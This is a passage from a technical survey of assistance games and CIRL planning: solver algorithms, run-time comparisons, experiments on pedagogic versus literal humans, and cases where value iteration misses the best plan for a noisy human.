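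There can be several such points. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Matching the colors is the obvious convention, but the reverse is also consistent if both players expect it. They suggest that people pick whichever convention stands out, and that a robot designed to work with people would need to do the same.

Some fixed points are also worse than others. In the three-signal kitchen with ε = 0.3, suppose the robot follows the second plan and serves the safe dish after both bread and waiting. A sandwich-lover then has no reason to prefer bread to waiting. If she breaks ties at random, she picks each 45% of the time, and a robot that sees bread is only 82% sure that she wants a sandwich. The safe dish is the right response to that belief, so neither player can gain by changing alone, even though they earn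 0.879 and could earn 0.887 if both changed.

Malik and colleagues avoid the circularity by having a plan specify a response to each human action rather than to each belief. The plan alone then determines the human's Q-values, which in turn determine the belief. The planner can compute the full value of both plans and pick the better one. It still can't make the human adopt the matching convention, and value iteration gives no reason to prefer any one of the six plans that earn 0.887 in the three-signal kitchen.

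### What the optimality proof covers

Malik and colleagues prove in their first theorem that value iteration with the modified update finds an optimal policy for any CIRL game. The α-vectors give the human's Q-values, and the inner max always selects the action with the highest Q-value, so the update never prunes her optimal action. The best policy that remains at the end must therefore be optimal.

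This argument relies on the max, so it covers the rational human. The general form of the update has a weighted average in place of the max, and Malik and colleagues offer no separate proof that value iteration remains optimal with it. They say only that value iteration can now solve games with an imperfect human. The update does give the correct value of any one plan for any human whose choices follow the model. Whether the planner can safely discard plans on the way back to the first turn is a further question, and Kleine Büning and colleagues note that when the human responds suboptimally, there may be no robot policy that is best from every starting state. (The three-signal kitchen avoids the problem, because the comparison includes all 27 complete plans.)

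### Run times

Malik and colleagues compared the two versions of value iteration in kitchens of different sizes. The first comparison used two ingredients, so each player had three actions, and varied the number of recipes from two to six. The robot initially assigned every recipe equal probability.

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions in the older method | Older method | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
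| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

On a computer with 16 GB of memory, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster with three recipes, far more than the factor of 3³ = 27 that the theorem gives for a single step. The speedup grows over several steps because value iteration builds longer plans out of shorter ones. A planner with k actions has k one-turn plans. If it can observe three different human actions, it can build k × k³ two-turn plans before it discards any. The older method therefore has about 530,000 two-turn plans with two recipes, 43 million with three and 3.5 billion with four. Going from two recipes to three multiplies the number of plans by 81, and the measured time rose by a factor of 89. The modified update has 81 two-turn plans for any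 number of recipes, because an extra recipe only adds entries to each α-vector.

Adding ingredients makes the problem harder for both methods, because it increases both the robot's actions and the human actions that a plan must respond to. With three ingredients, the modified update took five seconds, while the older method had not finished after two hours. A kitchen with three ingredients and two recipes has about a billion two-turn plans under the older method and 1,024 under the modified one.

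These comparisons show that the modified update is a far better algorithm for the rational human, the only kind for whom the older method gives an optimal policy. They are also relevant to a human who errs, because the complexity is the same for her. But the kitchens are tiny, and a method that needs five seconds for three ingredients would be too slow for a real recipe.

### Approximate solvers

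For larger games, Malik and colleagues built the same idea into two approximate POMDP solvers. Point-based value iteration (PBVI) plans for a limited set of beliefs instead of every possible one, and keeps the best α-vector for each. It then simulates play forward from these beliefs, adds some of the new beliefs it reaches to the set, and repeats the backups.

In the adapted version, the solver computes the human's Q-values from the stored α-vectors, turns them into action probabilities with the human model, and uses these in the backup. It uses the same probabilities with Bayes' rule to find the beliefs it adds. The backup printed in Malik and colleagues' paper chooses the best further plan separately for each human action. But the probability that the human picks tomatoes also depends on what the robot would do if she picked bread, so an implementation has to consider the further plans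 together.

They also prove a bound on the error of the adapted solver:

error ≤ (R_max − R_min) · δ / (1−γ)²,

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards and δ is the largest distance from any belief the game can reach to the nearest point in the set. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The bound guarantees that a dense enough set of points gives a good answer, but it is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, the error could be as large as 400 times δ. Even with two dishes, the solver would need hundreds of evenly spaced points before the bound ruled out an error of 1, which is already the whole value of dinner.

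In practice, the solver did much better than this. Malik and colleagues gave standard PBVI and the adapted version one hour each. With three or four ingredients, both reached the highest possible value, 0.9025. With five, standard PBVI scored 0. The adapted version reached the maximum with five, six and seven ingredients. In a separate test with four recipes, the adapted version scored 0.68 and the standard one 0.45.

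The other solver, POMCP, arranges its simulated games in a tree of possible histories, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The number of branches at each point depends on the number of actions, so the coordinator's huge action space is a poor fit for it. In the adapted version, a branch of the tree is a single robot action followed by a single human action. Each human action has a separate value estimate for every θ. A simulation proceeds as follows:

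1. Draw a θ from the current belief.
2. Choose the robot action with the highest sum of estimated value and exploration bonus.
3. Add the bonus to the human's estimates for this θ, and draw her action from the human model.
4. Continue until the simulation reaches a new part of the tree, then let both players act at random to the end of the game.
5. Use the total reward to update the estimates along the path, including the human's estimates for this θ.

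The solver stores the states that passed through each point in the search tree, and their proportions are the robot's belief there, so it doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule explicitly. In the three-signal kitchen with ε = 0.3, for example, it would draw soup in half of the simulations. Once its estimates of the human's Q-values had settled on the first plan, about eight in nine of the simulations in which she picked tomatoes would be ones with soup. Early in the search, the proportions can be wrong because the human's simulated choices depend on those estimates, which are still poor.

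Malik and colleagues prove that with suitable exploration, the bias of the estimates shrinks in proportion to (log N)/N after N visits. Like the theorem on exact value iteration, their proof assumes a human who picks the action with the highest estimate, though the pseudocode accepts any human model based on Q-values.

They compared the adapted solver with standard POMCP and with FV-POMCP, a variant for teams whose members can see each other's actions, giving each 30,000 simulations. With two recipes, standard POMCP did poorly once there were more than four ingredients, and with six or seven only the adapted solver could solve the game. With four recipes and four ingredients, the differences were smaller. The adapted solver earned 0.63 on average, FV-POMCP 0.51 and standard POMCP 0.43, and the ranges of their results overlapped. The largest game they solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

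A second test used a rover that collects rocks on Mars. The human knows which types of rock are scientifically valuable and steers the rover during working hours, and the rover drives itself for the rest of the day. Each action is a whole route, so the number of possible actions grows quickly with the length of the route. When the rover could take more than one step on its own, both standard solvers ran out of memory almost immediately. The adapted solver handled two steps for each player within two hours.

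### What remains hard

The modified update removes the exponent |Θ| from the number of actions, but the number of conditional plans still grows exponentially. In a one-round game like the three-signal kitchen, the robot has |Aᴿ|^|Aᴴ| plans. With ten human actions and ten dishes to serve, that is ten billion plans, even if the robot considers only a few rewards possible.

A cleverer exact method is unlikely to avoid this kind of growth altogether. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game in which the human acts, the assistant responds, and the two repeat this over many rounds with a reward parameter that may change each time. They count |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|^|Aᴴ| pairs of policies, which gives the 243 pairs of the three-signal kitchen. They prove that no algorithm whose running time per round is polynomial in the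 numbers of rewards and actions can reliably approach more than 1−1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would earn. (The proof assumes that the complexity classes RP and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe.)

The same work gives efficient algorithms that do reach 63% in the long run, even though the human and the assistant learn separately. The algorithms exploit diminishing returns. An extra response by the assistant helps only for rewards where it beats what the human could already get, so it adds less when the assistant already has many responses. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the earlier algorithm of Malik and colleagues performs well in experiments but has no proof that it can learn to play optimally. Their own guarantee requires the human to follow a particular learning algorithm, a stronger assumption than an ε-greedy or Boltzmann model of her errors.

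A designer could also look for games whose structure makes them easy to solve. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider planning over beliefs too slow for a robot that has to respond in real time, even with the exponential saving. They identify games in which the human can reveal her goal with one action without giving up any reward. In their example, the human and the robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more to make one of two shapes, which only the human knows. One shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, added in either order.

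A robot that expects the human to ignore it learns little when she places a block at the side, because that is a good move for both shapes. If its initial belief in the first shape is b, that belief can rise to at most 2b/(1+b), however rational it thinks she is. When b is below one third, this is less than one half, so the robot builds the second shape even if she wants the first. A human who foresees this will start on top if she wants the second shape. A block at the side then signals the first shape, and a robot that expects this reasoning can act on it at once. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compute this convention with a procedure whose running time grows only as |Θ|·|Aᴴ|·|Aᴿ|, and prove that it is optimal for this class of games.

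The proof takes the limit in which the human is perfectly rational. If she followed the same convention but were ε-greedy with ε = 0.3, she would place her block in the wrong position 15% of the time. A block at the side would no longer make the robot certain of the first shape, and if its initial belief in that shape were below 15%, it would still build the second.

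## The cooking game: what happened when the robot's model and the human differed

The planner from the last section looks for the best plan given the robot's model of the human. Malik and colleagues also tested what happens when the human doesn't behave as that model predicts. Their simulated humans varied in how often they erred and in whether they were pedagogic or literal. Whether the humans taught the robot mattered more than how the robot expected them to err.

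### Teaching by waiting

Suppose again that the human wants soup or a sandwich, and the robot begins by making meat. A literal human chooses as if she were cooking alone, picking at random among the ingredients her dish needs. These are meat, bread and tomatoes for soup, and meat and bread for a sandwich. If she picks tomatoes, the robot can infer that she wants soup. She picks bread with probability one third if she wants soup and one half if she wants a sandwich, so a robot that started at even odds assigns soup a 40% probability after seeing her pick bread. A human who wants soup starts with meat or bread two times out of three, and the robot then wrongly considers a sandwich more likely.

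A pedagogic human avoids this by choosing tomatoes to signal soup and waiting to signal a sandwich, as in the last section, and the robot interprets both signals correctly. In a two-turn game, the players can still finish the sandwich after the human waits, because it takes three portions and they have four moves between them.

Malik and colleagues compared a pedagogic human with a literal one in kitchens with three ingredients and different numbers of recipes. The pedagogic human and a robot that expected her to teach always made the right dish, while the literal human and a robot that expected a literal human failed up to half the time.

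Some of these failures may come from poor coordination rather than ambiguous ingredients. The literal human looks at what is on the counter but ignores what the robot is about to do, so she may make meat in the same turn as the robot, and two portions are too many for either dish. Her success rate therefore reflects how poorly she coordinates with the robot as well as how poorly she teaches it.

### Sixteen pairs of human and robot

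In their main test, Malik and colleagues used three ingredients and four recipes. They computed a robot policy for each of four models of the human (pedagogic or literal, rational or Boltzmann-rational) and paired each robot with each kind of human. The table gives the proportion of games in which the pair made the right dish.

| Real human | Robot expects rational, pedagogic | Robot expects Boltzmann, pedagogic | Robot expects rational, literal | Robot expects Boltzmann, literal | Average |
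|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, pedagogic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.754 | 0.939 |
| Boltzmann, pedagogic | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.752 | 0.914 |
| Rational, literal | 0.743 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.699 |
| Boltzmann, literal | 0.357 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.484 | 0.407 |
| Average | 0.765 | 0.766 | 0.762 | 0.664 | |

A pedagogic human succeeded 94% of the time on average if she was rational and 91% if she was Boltzmann-rational, while a literal human succeeded 70% and 41% of the time, respectively. Random errors lowered the success rate by 2.5 percentage points for the pedagogic human and by 29 points for the literal human.

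The robot's assumptions mattered less. Three of the four robots succeeded in about 76% of their games, and among robots that expected teaching, also expecting errors made almost no difference on average. With a rational teacher, even the robot that expected a rational literal human succeeded every time.

The robot that expected a noisy literal human was the exception, making the right dish only 75% of the time with a rational teacher. The other three robots always succeeded with that teacher. Malik and colleagues don't explain the drop, but a robot that expects frequent errors may treat a clear signal as a mistake. With a noisy literal human, the same robot did better than the others, scoring 0.484, compared with 0.357 for the robot that expected a rational teacher. The noisy literal human was the only one who gained much from a robot with the right model.

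Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. For example, with a rational literal human, the robot with the correct model succeeded 69.8% of the time, and the robot that expected a rational teacher succeeded 74.3% of the time. If the planning is exact, a wrong model can't do better on average than the correct one.

The simulation probably also makes teaching look easier than it is. The simulated teacher presumably knew the robot's plan, which a real cook wouldn't, and that may be why she succeeded even with a robot that didn't expect any signals.

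In a follow-up with the same numbers of ingredients and recipes, Malik and colleagues simulated five kinds of human, each with and without a bias towards waiting: rational, Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 or 5, and ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 or 0.01. The biased human received an extra reward of 0.25 each time she waited, compared with 1 for dinner. This could interfere with teaching because waiting is one of her signals to the robot. Other things being equal, the bonus multiplies a Boltzmann human's odds of waiting by 1.3 if β = 1 and by 3.5 if β = 5. It changes an ε-greedy human's behaviour only if it makes waiting her best action, in which case she waits almost every time.

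As before, pedagogic humans succeeded much more often, and errors and bias reduced their success by less. The bias was milder than the earlier bread habit, which made the human take bread regardless of what she wanted. A rational human will wait for a bonus of 0.25 only if waiting lowers her chance of dinner by less than a quarter.

### An earlier kitchen with a noisy teacher

Fisac and colleagues had already studied a pedagogic human who errs. She is Boltzmann-rational and knows or can infer the robot's belief, and the noise in her choices also represents her mistakes in estimating that belief. For a game with two recipes, they discretised the robot's belief, so the planner uses only a limited set of probabilities.

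In the ChefWorld kitchen, ingredients go through several stages. Soup requires puréed tomatoes and toasted bread but no spinach. Salad requires chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast, so the human can't finish either dish alone.

In the cooking example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes that she wants salad. She waits on the second turn. If the robot expects her to teach, it reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. A robot that expects a literal human sees the same actions but fails to infer the right dish. The robot's assumption about teaching decides the outcome here, but it mattered much less on average in the sixteen pairings.

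Fisac and colleagues also used a modified form of POMDP value iteration to solve games with four recipes. They compared two human-robot pairs, one with a pedagogic human and a robot that expected teaching, and the other with a literal human and a robot that expected none. The table gives their success rates.

| Pair | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal human, robot expects no teaching | 0.235 | 0.378 | 0.456 | 0.708 |
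| Pedagogic human, robot expects teaching | 0.292 | 0.703 | 0.973 | 1.000 |

At β = 1, teaching hardly helps because the human can't send a reliable signal. If dinner is worth 1, she is at most 2.7 times as likely to take her best action as her worst. That ratio can reach 12 at β = 2.5 and 148 at β = 5. A pedagogic human with β = 2.5 does about as well as a literal human who never errs.

The human and the robot change together in this comparison, so it can't show which of them caused the improvement, but the sixteen pairings can. Where the robot's model of the human was correct, the pairings gave results similar to those in this comparison: 1 and 0.969 for the two pedagogic humans, and 0.698 and 0.484 for the two literal ones. But five people worked on both papers, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

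### Twelve people and two robots

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study to test whether real people would teach a robot in this way. Twelve people cooked with two virtual robots, one designed for a human who teaches and the other for a literal human. Each person played one game with each robot for every number of recipes from two to five, for a total of 96 games. Each game had three ingredients and two turns, and the person saw the robot's move before choosing their own.

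Across all games, the robot that expected teaching did only marginally better (p = 0.08). Its advantage depended on the number of recipes (p = 0.002) and was clear only with five. Participants preferred it more consistently than it outperformed the other robot. Ten of the twelve preferred working with it, nine found it easier to work with, and it got higher ratings for trust, capability and fluency.

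Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One described picking ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". If most of them did this, they were teaching both robots, and the robot that expected teaching made better use of it.

Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary, although they later describe its evidence as strong. The result for five recipes rests on only 12 games with each robot. Ten of the participants were men, ten had a technical background, and all were between 18 and 25. Malik and colleagues told the participants that one robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other an "observer" that would learn by watching. This may have influenced the ratings and encouraged people to teach. Someone with a household robot wouldn't receive such an explanation, and would often have to teach for more than two turns.

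### How people teach by demonstration

In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues had already tested whether people act differently when they know someone is learning from them. They recruited 60 people online for each of two experiments. In the first, participants moved to one of three goals in a grid. Those whose bonus depended on how well a partner learned from watching them chose a route that ruled out the other goals in 1.8 out of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who were only trying to reach the goal.

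In the second experiment, participants crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles to reach a goal. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty of two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. Half of them played only for their own points, and the other half also earned the points of a person who would watch their route and then play on a different grid. The second group visited more of the safe colours and often went back and forth between them. They revisited squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the first group.

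A robot that expected a literal human might mistake these detours for errors and conclude that she has a low β. But Ho and colleagues found that a model of deliberate teaching fit these routes better than a Boltzmann model of ordinary goal-seeking, even when they let the Boltzmann model's noise level vary freely. The participants who were teaching also earned about as much in the grid as those who were not (p = 0.80).

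Ho and colleagues also gave the routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the person is not teaching. The algorithm estimated the values of the tiles more accurately when the person was teaching than when they were not. A robot can therefore benefit from being taught even if it doesn't expect it, as one of the robots in the cooking simulation did.

### Is it safer to expect a literal human?

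In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask which assumption a robot should make if it doesn't know whether the human is teaching. They illustrate the risk of assuming wrongly with a robot that must learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human picks the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always picks the grass. If the grass is forbidden, both pick the pavement.

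Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one half that the grass is allowed, then sees the human on the pavement. It lowers that probability to one third if it expects a literal human, and to zero if it expects a teacher. But a literal human takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is allowed, and a robot that expects a teacher then wrongly becomes certain that the grass is not allowed. A robot that expects a literal human but meets a teacher is only less confident than it could be.

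Milli and Dragan also give a general proof. Let U(H, R) be the shared payoff of a human H and a robot R. H₀ is the literal human and R₀ the best robot for her. H₁ is a pedagogic human who does at least as well with R₀ as the literal human does, and R₁ is the best robot for H₁. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best one for its own human, and the middle inequality follows from the definition of H₁. A robot that wrongly expects a literal human therefore gets at least as much reward as one that wrongly expects a teacher. This is true however irrational the humans are, as long as they fit that definition. Milli and Dragan conclude that assuming a literal human is more robust.

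The proof supports this conclusion if the goal is to avoid the worst case, since the lowest payoff in the ranking goes to the robot that expects teaching. But the two mistaken robots are paired with different humans. Because the robot can't choose its human, the relevant comparison is how much payoff each assumption loses with the same human.

In the cooking simulation, the four pairs with Boltzmann-rational humans follow the ranking exactly, with success rates of 0.969, 0.752, 0.484 and 0.409. But wrongly expecting a literal human lowers the success rate by 0.217, while wrongly expecting a teacher lowers it by only 0.075. If the human could only be literal or a teacher, the robot should expect a teacher whenever the chance of one is above about 26%.

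### When the teachers were real

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on routes that real people took in Ho and colleagues' second experiment. They took the models of the human from a follow-up paper, *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, with the settings that best matched human behaviour. The modelled teacher is Boltzmann-rational but gets an extra reward for increasing the literal robot's belief in the true reward function. Each robot had to guess which of the eight reward functions was correct.

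As the proof predicts, the robot that assumed people were teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the robot that assumed people were literal did with teachers. But even when people were trying to teach, the robot that assumed teaching was slightly less accurate than the other robot, though not significantly. It had done better than the other robot with simulated teachers, so the real teachers must have differed from its model of them in ways that made it less accurate.

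Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people asked to teach weren't teaching all the time. The literal model described 89.7% of the people in the literal group better than the teaching model did, but the teaching model better described only 70% of those asked to teach. When they simulated a population in which 70% taught and the rest were literal, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the accuracy of the robot that expected literal behavior hardly changed.

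They also tried a model in which a person follows the teaching model with probability α at each step and the literal model otherwise. The best single value was α = 0.5, and the robot's accuracy was still 97%. With a separate α for each person, its accuracy again fell to 90%. Even α = 0.01 or 0.99 described people far better than either pure model, probably because each pure model gives some human actions almost no probability, much as the rational model does with slips.

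The mixture explains only part of the result. An accuracy of 90% would still have been higher than the accuracy of the robot that expected literal people, so real teachers must also have deviated from the model in other ways. Giving the robot the mixture model didn't help, although that model predicted what people did much better.

Milli and Dragan explain that a model can predict actions better but be worse for inferring rewards. Their example, retold in the kitchen, has nine observations. Three come from people who want soup, two of whom pick tomatoes and one bread. Six come from people who want a sandwich, two of whom pick bread while four wait. One model matches these frequencies exactly. The other wrongly says that people who want a sandwich pick bread two thirds of the time. The first model makes the observed actions four times as likely. But if the robot considers both dishes equally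 likely beforehand, bread tells it nothing under the first model and favours the sandwich by 2 to 1 under the second. The second model then gives the nine true dishes a joint probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the first. (The paper prints a wrong exponent for the larger figure, which would reverse the result.)

This example depends on a wrong prior, since two thirds of these people want a sandwich. With the correct prior, the first model is better at inference too, by 0.148 to 0.128. But even with a correct prior, when all the available models are imperfect, the best one for prediction may not be the best one for inference. For example, if a model underestimates how often people pick meat by the same factor for every dish, its predictions become less accurate but its likelihood ratios don't change. This is consistent with the bound of Hong and colleagues, which only limits how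 large the error can be.

### Why the kitchen and the grid disagree

In simulation, a robot that expected teaching did better in both experiments when the human taught. With real people, the same assumption helped in the pilot kitchen and slightly hurt in the grid. The participants in the pilot knew which robot expected to be taught and had only two turns and a few ingredients to choose from, so there were few ways for their signals to differ from the robot's model. The people in the grid were teaching another person and could take any route they liked, and some took more than 25 steps. The pilot was also much smaller, and measured finished dishes instead of the accuracy of a single guess.

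Both experiments suggest that making robots easier to teach is worthwhile. Milli and Dragan argue that a simpler robot may even be better if people find it easier to teach, and Malik and colleagues planned to look for ways a robot could encourage teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a robot that expects to be taught responds more to what the human does, even if its model of the human is inaccurate, but they did not test this with people.

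The kitchens are small by current standards. *AssistanceZero* (2025) counts both among early games with about ten or fewer possible rewards and unrealistic goals. Later work has moved to other tasks, but the teachers in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) are still simulated. That paper scores each teacher and learner pair by multiplying how often the learner infers the right goal by how often it reaches a goal. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a pedagogic teacher and a learner that expected teaching scored 0.62, while a naive teacher and a literal learner scored 0.15.

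*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) asked human participants to judge which gem another person was trying to reach and which keys a robot should fetch to help. The paper's model of a cooperative assistant matched their judgements about the goal better than the alternatives did. Participants did not teach a robot themselves.

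## The maze game: why value iteration can miss the best plan for a noisy human

Value iteration chooses the robot's late actions before it evaluates the earlier turns. This order can miss the best plan when the human is noisy. If she knows that the robot will help her after a bad move, she may make that move more often, so the robot may do better by ruling out the help in advance. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that this can happen with both Boltzmann-rational and ε-greedy humans. Their result is also relevant to the cooking game, because the planner there discards plans as it works back to the first turn.

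### Two doors at a time

In their maze game, the human and the robot move a cart through a 7-by-7 grid with locked doors between the cells. At each step, the robot unlocks two of the four doors around the cart, and the human tries to move the cart through one of them before they fall shut again. Three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, lie somewhere in the grid, and only the human knows where. The robot commits to a complete policy at the start of each episode, and the human sees this policy before she responds. In effect, the robot builds a maze and she finds her way through it. (Game theorists call a game in which one player commits first a Stackelberg game.)

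If the human is rational and the robot knows the reward, planning is easy. The robot computes the best pair of policies and commits to its own, and the human's best response then earns as much as her policy in that pair would. No other policy for the robot earns more, whichever state the cart starts in, and Kleine Büning and colleagues call such a policy dominating. An ordinary single-player decision problem always has a dominating policy, and value iteration relies on this when it picks the best action for each state separately.

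With a noisy human, a dominating policy may not exist, even if the robot knows the reward. Theorem 3 of the paper proves this for any human who picks actions with probability proportional to a strictly increasing function of their Q-values, including the Boltzmann human. Lemma 3 proves it for the ε-greedy human. Both proofs use small counterexamples that are easy to restate in the maze game.

### A door better left locked

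The cart stands at a fork. The main passage leads to a reward of 3. The side passage leads to a reward of 1 behind a locked door that only the robot can unlock. The human is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and there is no discounting.

If the robot's policy is to unlock the door, she takes the main passage with probability e³/(e³ + e¹) = 88.1%, and the fork is worth 0.881 × 3 + 0.119 × 1 = 2.76. If the policy is to keep it locked, she takes the main passage with probability e³/(e³ + 1) = 95.3%, and the fork is worth 2.86. Keeping the door locked lowers the reward for going there from 1 to 0, but she goes there less than half as often.

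Once the cart is in the side passage, though, unlocking the door earns 1 and leaving it locked earns 0, so the best policy from the fork is no longer the best one. Value iteration evaluates the side passage first and selects unlocking there. It then computes the fork's value with that choice fixed, which gives 2.76, and so misses the policy of leaving the door locked, which is worth 2.86 from the fork.

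The robot has to commit in advance because it would always want to change its mind at the door. The table separates what the human expects from what the robot does:

| | Robot unlocks the door | Robot keeps it locked |
|---|---|---|
| She expects it to unlock the door | 2.76 | 2.64 |
| She expects it to keep the door locked | 2.91 | 2.86 |

Unlocking the door earns more than keeping it locked, whatever the human expects, so a robot that decides only when it reaches the door will unlock it. A human who knows this will expect the robot to unlock the door, and they get a value of 2.76. They get 2.86 only if the robot commits to keeping the door locked and the human believes it. If she doesn't know about the commitment, keeping the door locked lowers the value to 2.64.

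With a main reward of 3 and β = 1, the robot should keep the door locked unless the side reward is above about 2.66. With the same main reward and a side reward of 1, it should unlock the door if β is below about 0.52, because such a noisy human often enters the side passage anyway. The proof of Theorem 3 relies on the fact that, for any side reward, raising the main reward far enough makes it better to keep the door locked, because every detour then loses more.

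A robot with memory could avoid the conflict between the two starting points. It would unlock the door if the episode began in the side passage and keep it locked if the human entered the passage from the fork. Kleine Büning and colleagues consider policies that depend only on the current state, like those that ordinary value iteration produces.

### A human who overlooks her own slips

The locked door would not help an ε-greedy human, because her slips don't become rarer when they lose more reward. The counterexample for her relies instead on how Kleine Büning and colleagues model her Q-values, which are calculated as if she will act perfectly from the next step on, although she won't.

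Let ε = 0.2, so that she makes the wrong choice between two actions 10% of the time. The main passage is now worth 1. The side passage leads to a room with two exits, one worth 2 and the other −17.1. If the robot keeps the exits locked, the room is worth 0. If it unlocks them, the room is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 17.1 = 0.09, so from inside the room unlocking is slightly better. (The penalty makes the room worth δ(1 − ε/2) with δ = 0.1, which is the form the lemma uses.)

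At the fork, however, a human who doesn't account for her slips expects to earn 2 in the unlocked room and heads for it. The fork is then worth only 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.181. If the robot commits to keeping the exits locked, she heads for the main passage and the fork is worth 0.9. Unlocking the exits therefore raises the value of the room by 0.09 but lowers the value of the fork by 0.719.

The robot can do slightly better by randomising. If it commits to unlocking the exits just under half of the time, the human expects a little less than 1 from the room and still prefers the main passage. When she enters the room by mistake, she sometimes finds the exits unlocked, which raises the value of the fork to about 0.9045. The proof compares only the two deterministic policies, but its conclusion still holds because always unlocking is best once she is in the room.

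The conflict disappears if she foresees her own slips. She then values the unlocked room at 0.09 and heads for the main passage. The fork is worth 0.909 with the exits unlocked and 0.9 with them locked, so unlocking is best from both places. Foresight makes no difference in the Boltzmann example, where she has no choices left after the fork.

### When the robot can safely discard a plan

In Malik and colleagues' cooking game, the human foresees her slips because her Q-values include them. The ε-greedy counterexample therefore doesn't apply there, but the Boltzmann one does. Neither paper works out which humans the pruning step is safe for. The following argument uses only their formulas but appears in neither paper.

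Let q₁, …, qₙ be the human's Q-values for her n actions, and let B(q) be what she earns on average when she chooses among them. For an ε-greedy human,

B(q) = (1−ε) · max qᵢ + (ε/n) · Σ qⱼ = maxᵢ [(1−ε)·qᵢ + (ε/n) · Σ qⱼ].

The right-hand side describes a rational human whose hand sometimes slips. She decides which ingredient to reach for, but with probability ε her hand goes to a random one instead. Her decision is optimal, and the slips are part of the environment. The value is a maximum of weighted sums with nonnegative weights.

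A long plan for the robot may contain a discarded plan, for instance as its response to tomatoes. If what the human reaches for when she wants each dish is held fixed, then so is what the robot believes after it sees tomatoes. The discarded plan isn't uniquely best under any belief, so some surviving plan does at least as well under this one, and the robot can swap it in without loss. If the human can then change what she reaches for, she will do so only if that raises the value further, because she shares the robot's reward. So for every plan that uses a discarded part, there is one at least as good that doesn't.

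This extends the optimality proof of Malik and colleagues from the rational human to the ε-greedy human who foresees her slips. For a Boltzmann human, the value is B(q) = Σ pᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ is her probability of taking action i. If qᵢ rises a little, the value changes at the rate

∂B/∂qᵢ = pᵢ · [1 + β·(qᵢ − B)].

The 1 in the bracket is the gain from the times she would have taken the action anyway. The other term is the effect of her taking it more often because it looks better. If the action is worse than her average by more than 1/β, the second effect outweighs the first, so improving the action lowers the value. At the fork with the door unlocked, the side passage is worth 1 and the average is 2.76, so the rate is 0.119 × (1 + 1 − 2.76) = −0.09.

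The same thing can happen in a kitchen. Suppose a human with β = 5 wants to make soup, which is worth 1. If she adds the wrong ingredient, the robot can either turn the result into a lesser soup worth 0.6 or leave it alone, which yields 0. Rescuing the soup is at least as good in every state, so the planner discards the plan of leaving it. But a human who expects the rescue adds the wrong ingredient 11.9% of the time, and the average value is 0.952. If the robot commits to leaving a spoiled soup alone, she makes that mistake only 0.7% of the time, and the average value rises to 0.993.

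Malik and colleagues' algorithm can therefore miss the best plan for a Boltzmann human, even though it correctly calculates the value of every plan it keeps. A planner could skip the pruning and compare all complete plans, as in the three-signal kitchen, but this is feasible only in very small games.

Pruning is still safe if her Q-values never differ by more than 1/β. The rate above then cannot be negative, and B also curves upwards, which is required for the swapping argument when her choice probabilities change smoothly. In a kitchen where dinner is worth 1, this condition holds for β = 1 but not for β = 5. With β = 1, rescuing the soup is better, by 0.84 to 0.73.

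When pruning removes the best plan for the human, the resulting loss is no larger than the most her errors could lose. A Boltzmann human's average loss is at most 0.28/β in the off-switch game, where she has two actions, and at most 0.60/β when she has four. The plan that survives pruning loses at most this much per turn compared with perfect play, and the best plan for her can't beat perfect play. For two turns, four actions and β = 5, the limit is 0.24, about a quarter of a dinner.

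### The same divide in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers also met this difference between the two kinds of noise in ordinary value iteration. *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) extended the theory from maximisation to a wider class of problems, including two-player games. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) restates its condition for convergence, which is that whatever replaces the maximum must be a non-expansion. This means that if no Q-value changes by more than some amount, the result doesn't change by more than that amount either.

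Asadi and Littman show that the ε-greedy average is a non-expansion but the Boltzmann average is not. The ε-greedy average is one because it mixes a maximum and a mean, which are both non-expansions. This result agrees with the argument about pruning. Each average rises by c if every Q-value rises by c, so its rates of change with respect to the Q-values add up to 1. If one rate is negative, the others must add up to more than 1, and the average can change by more than any Q-value does. At the fork, the Boltzmann average's two rates are −0.09 and 1.09.

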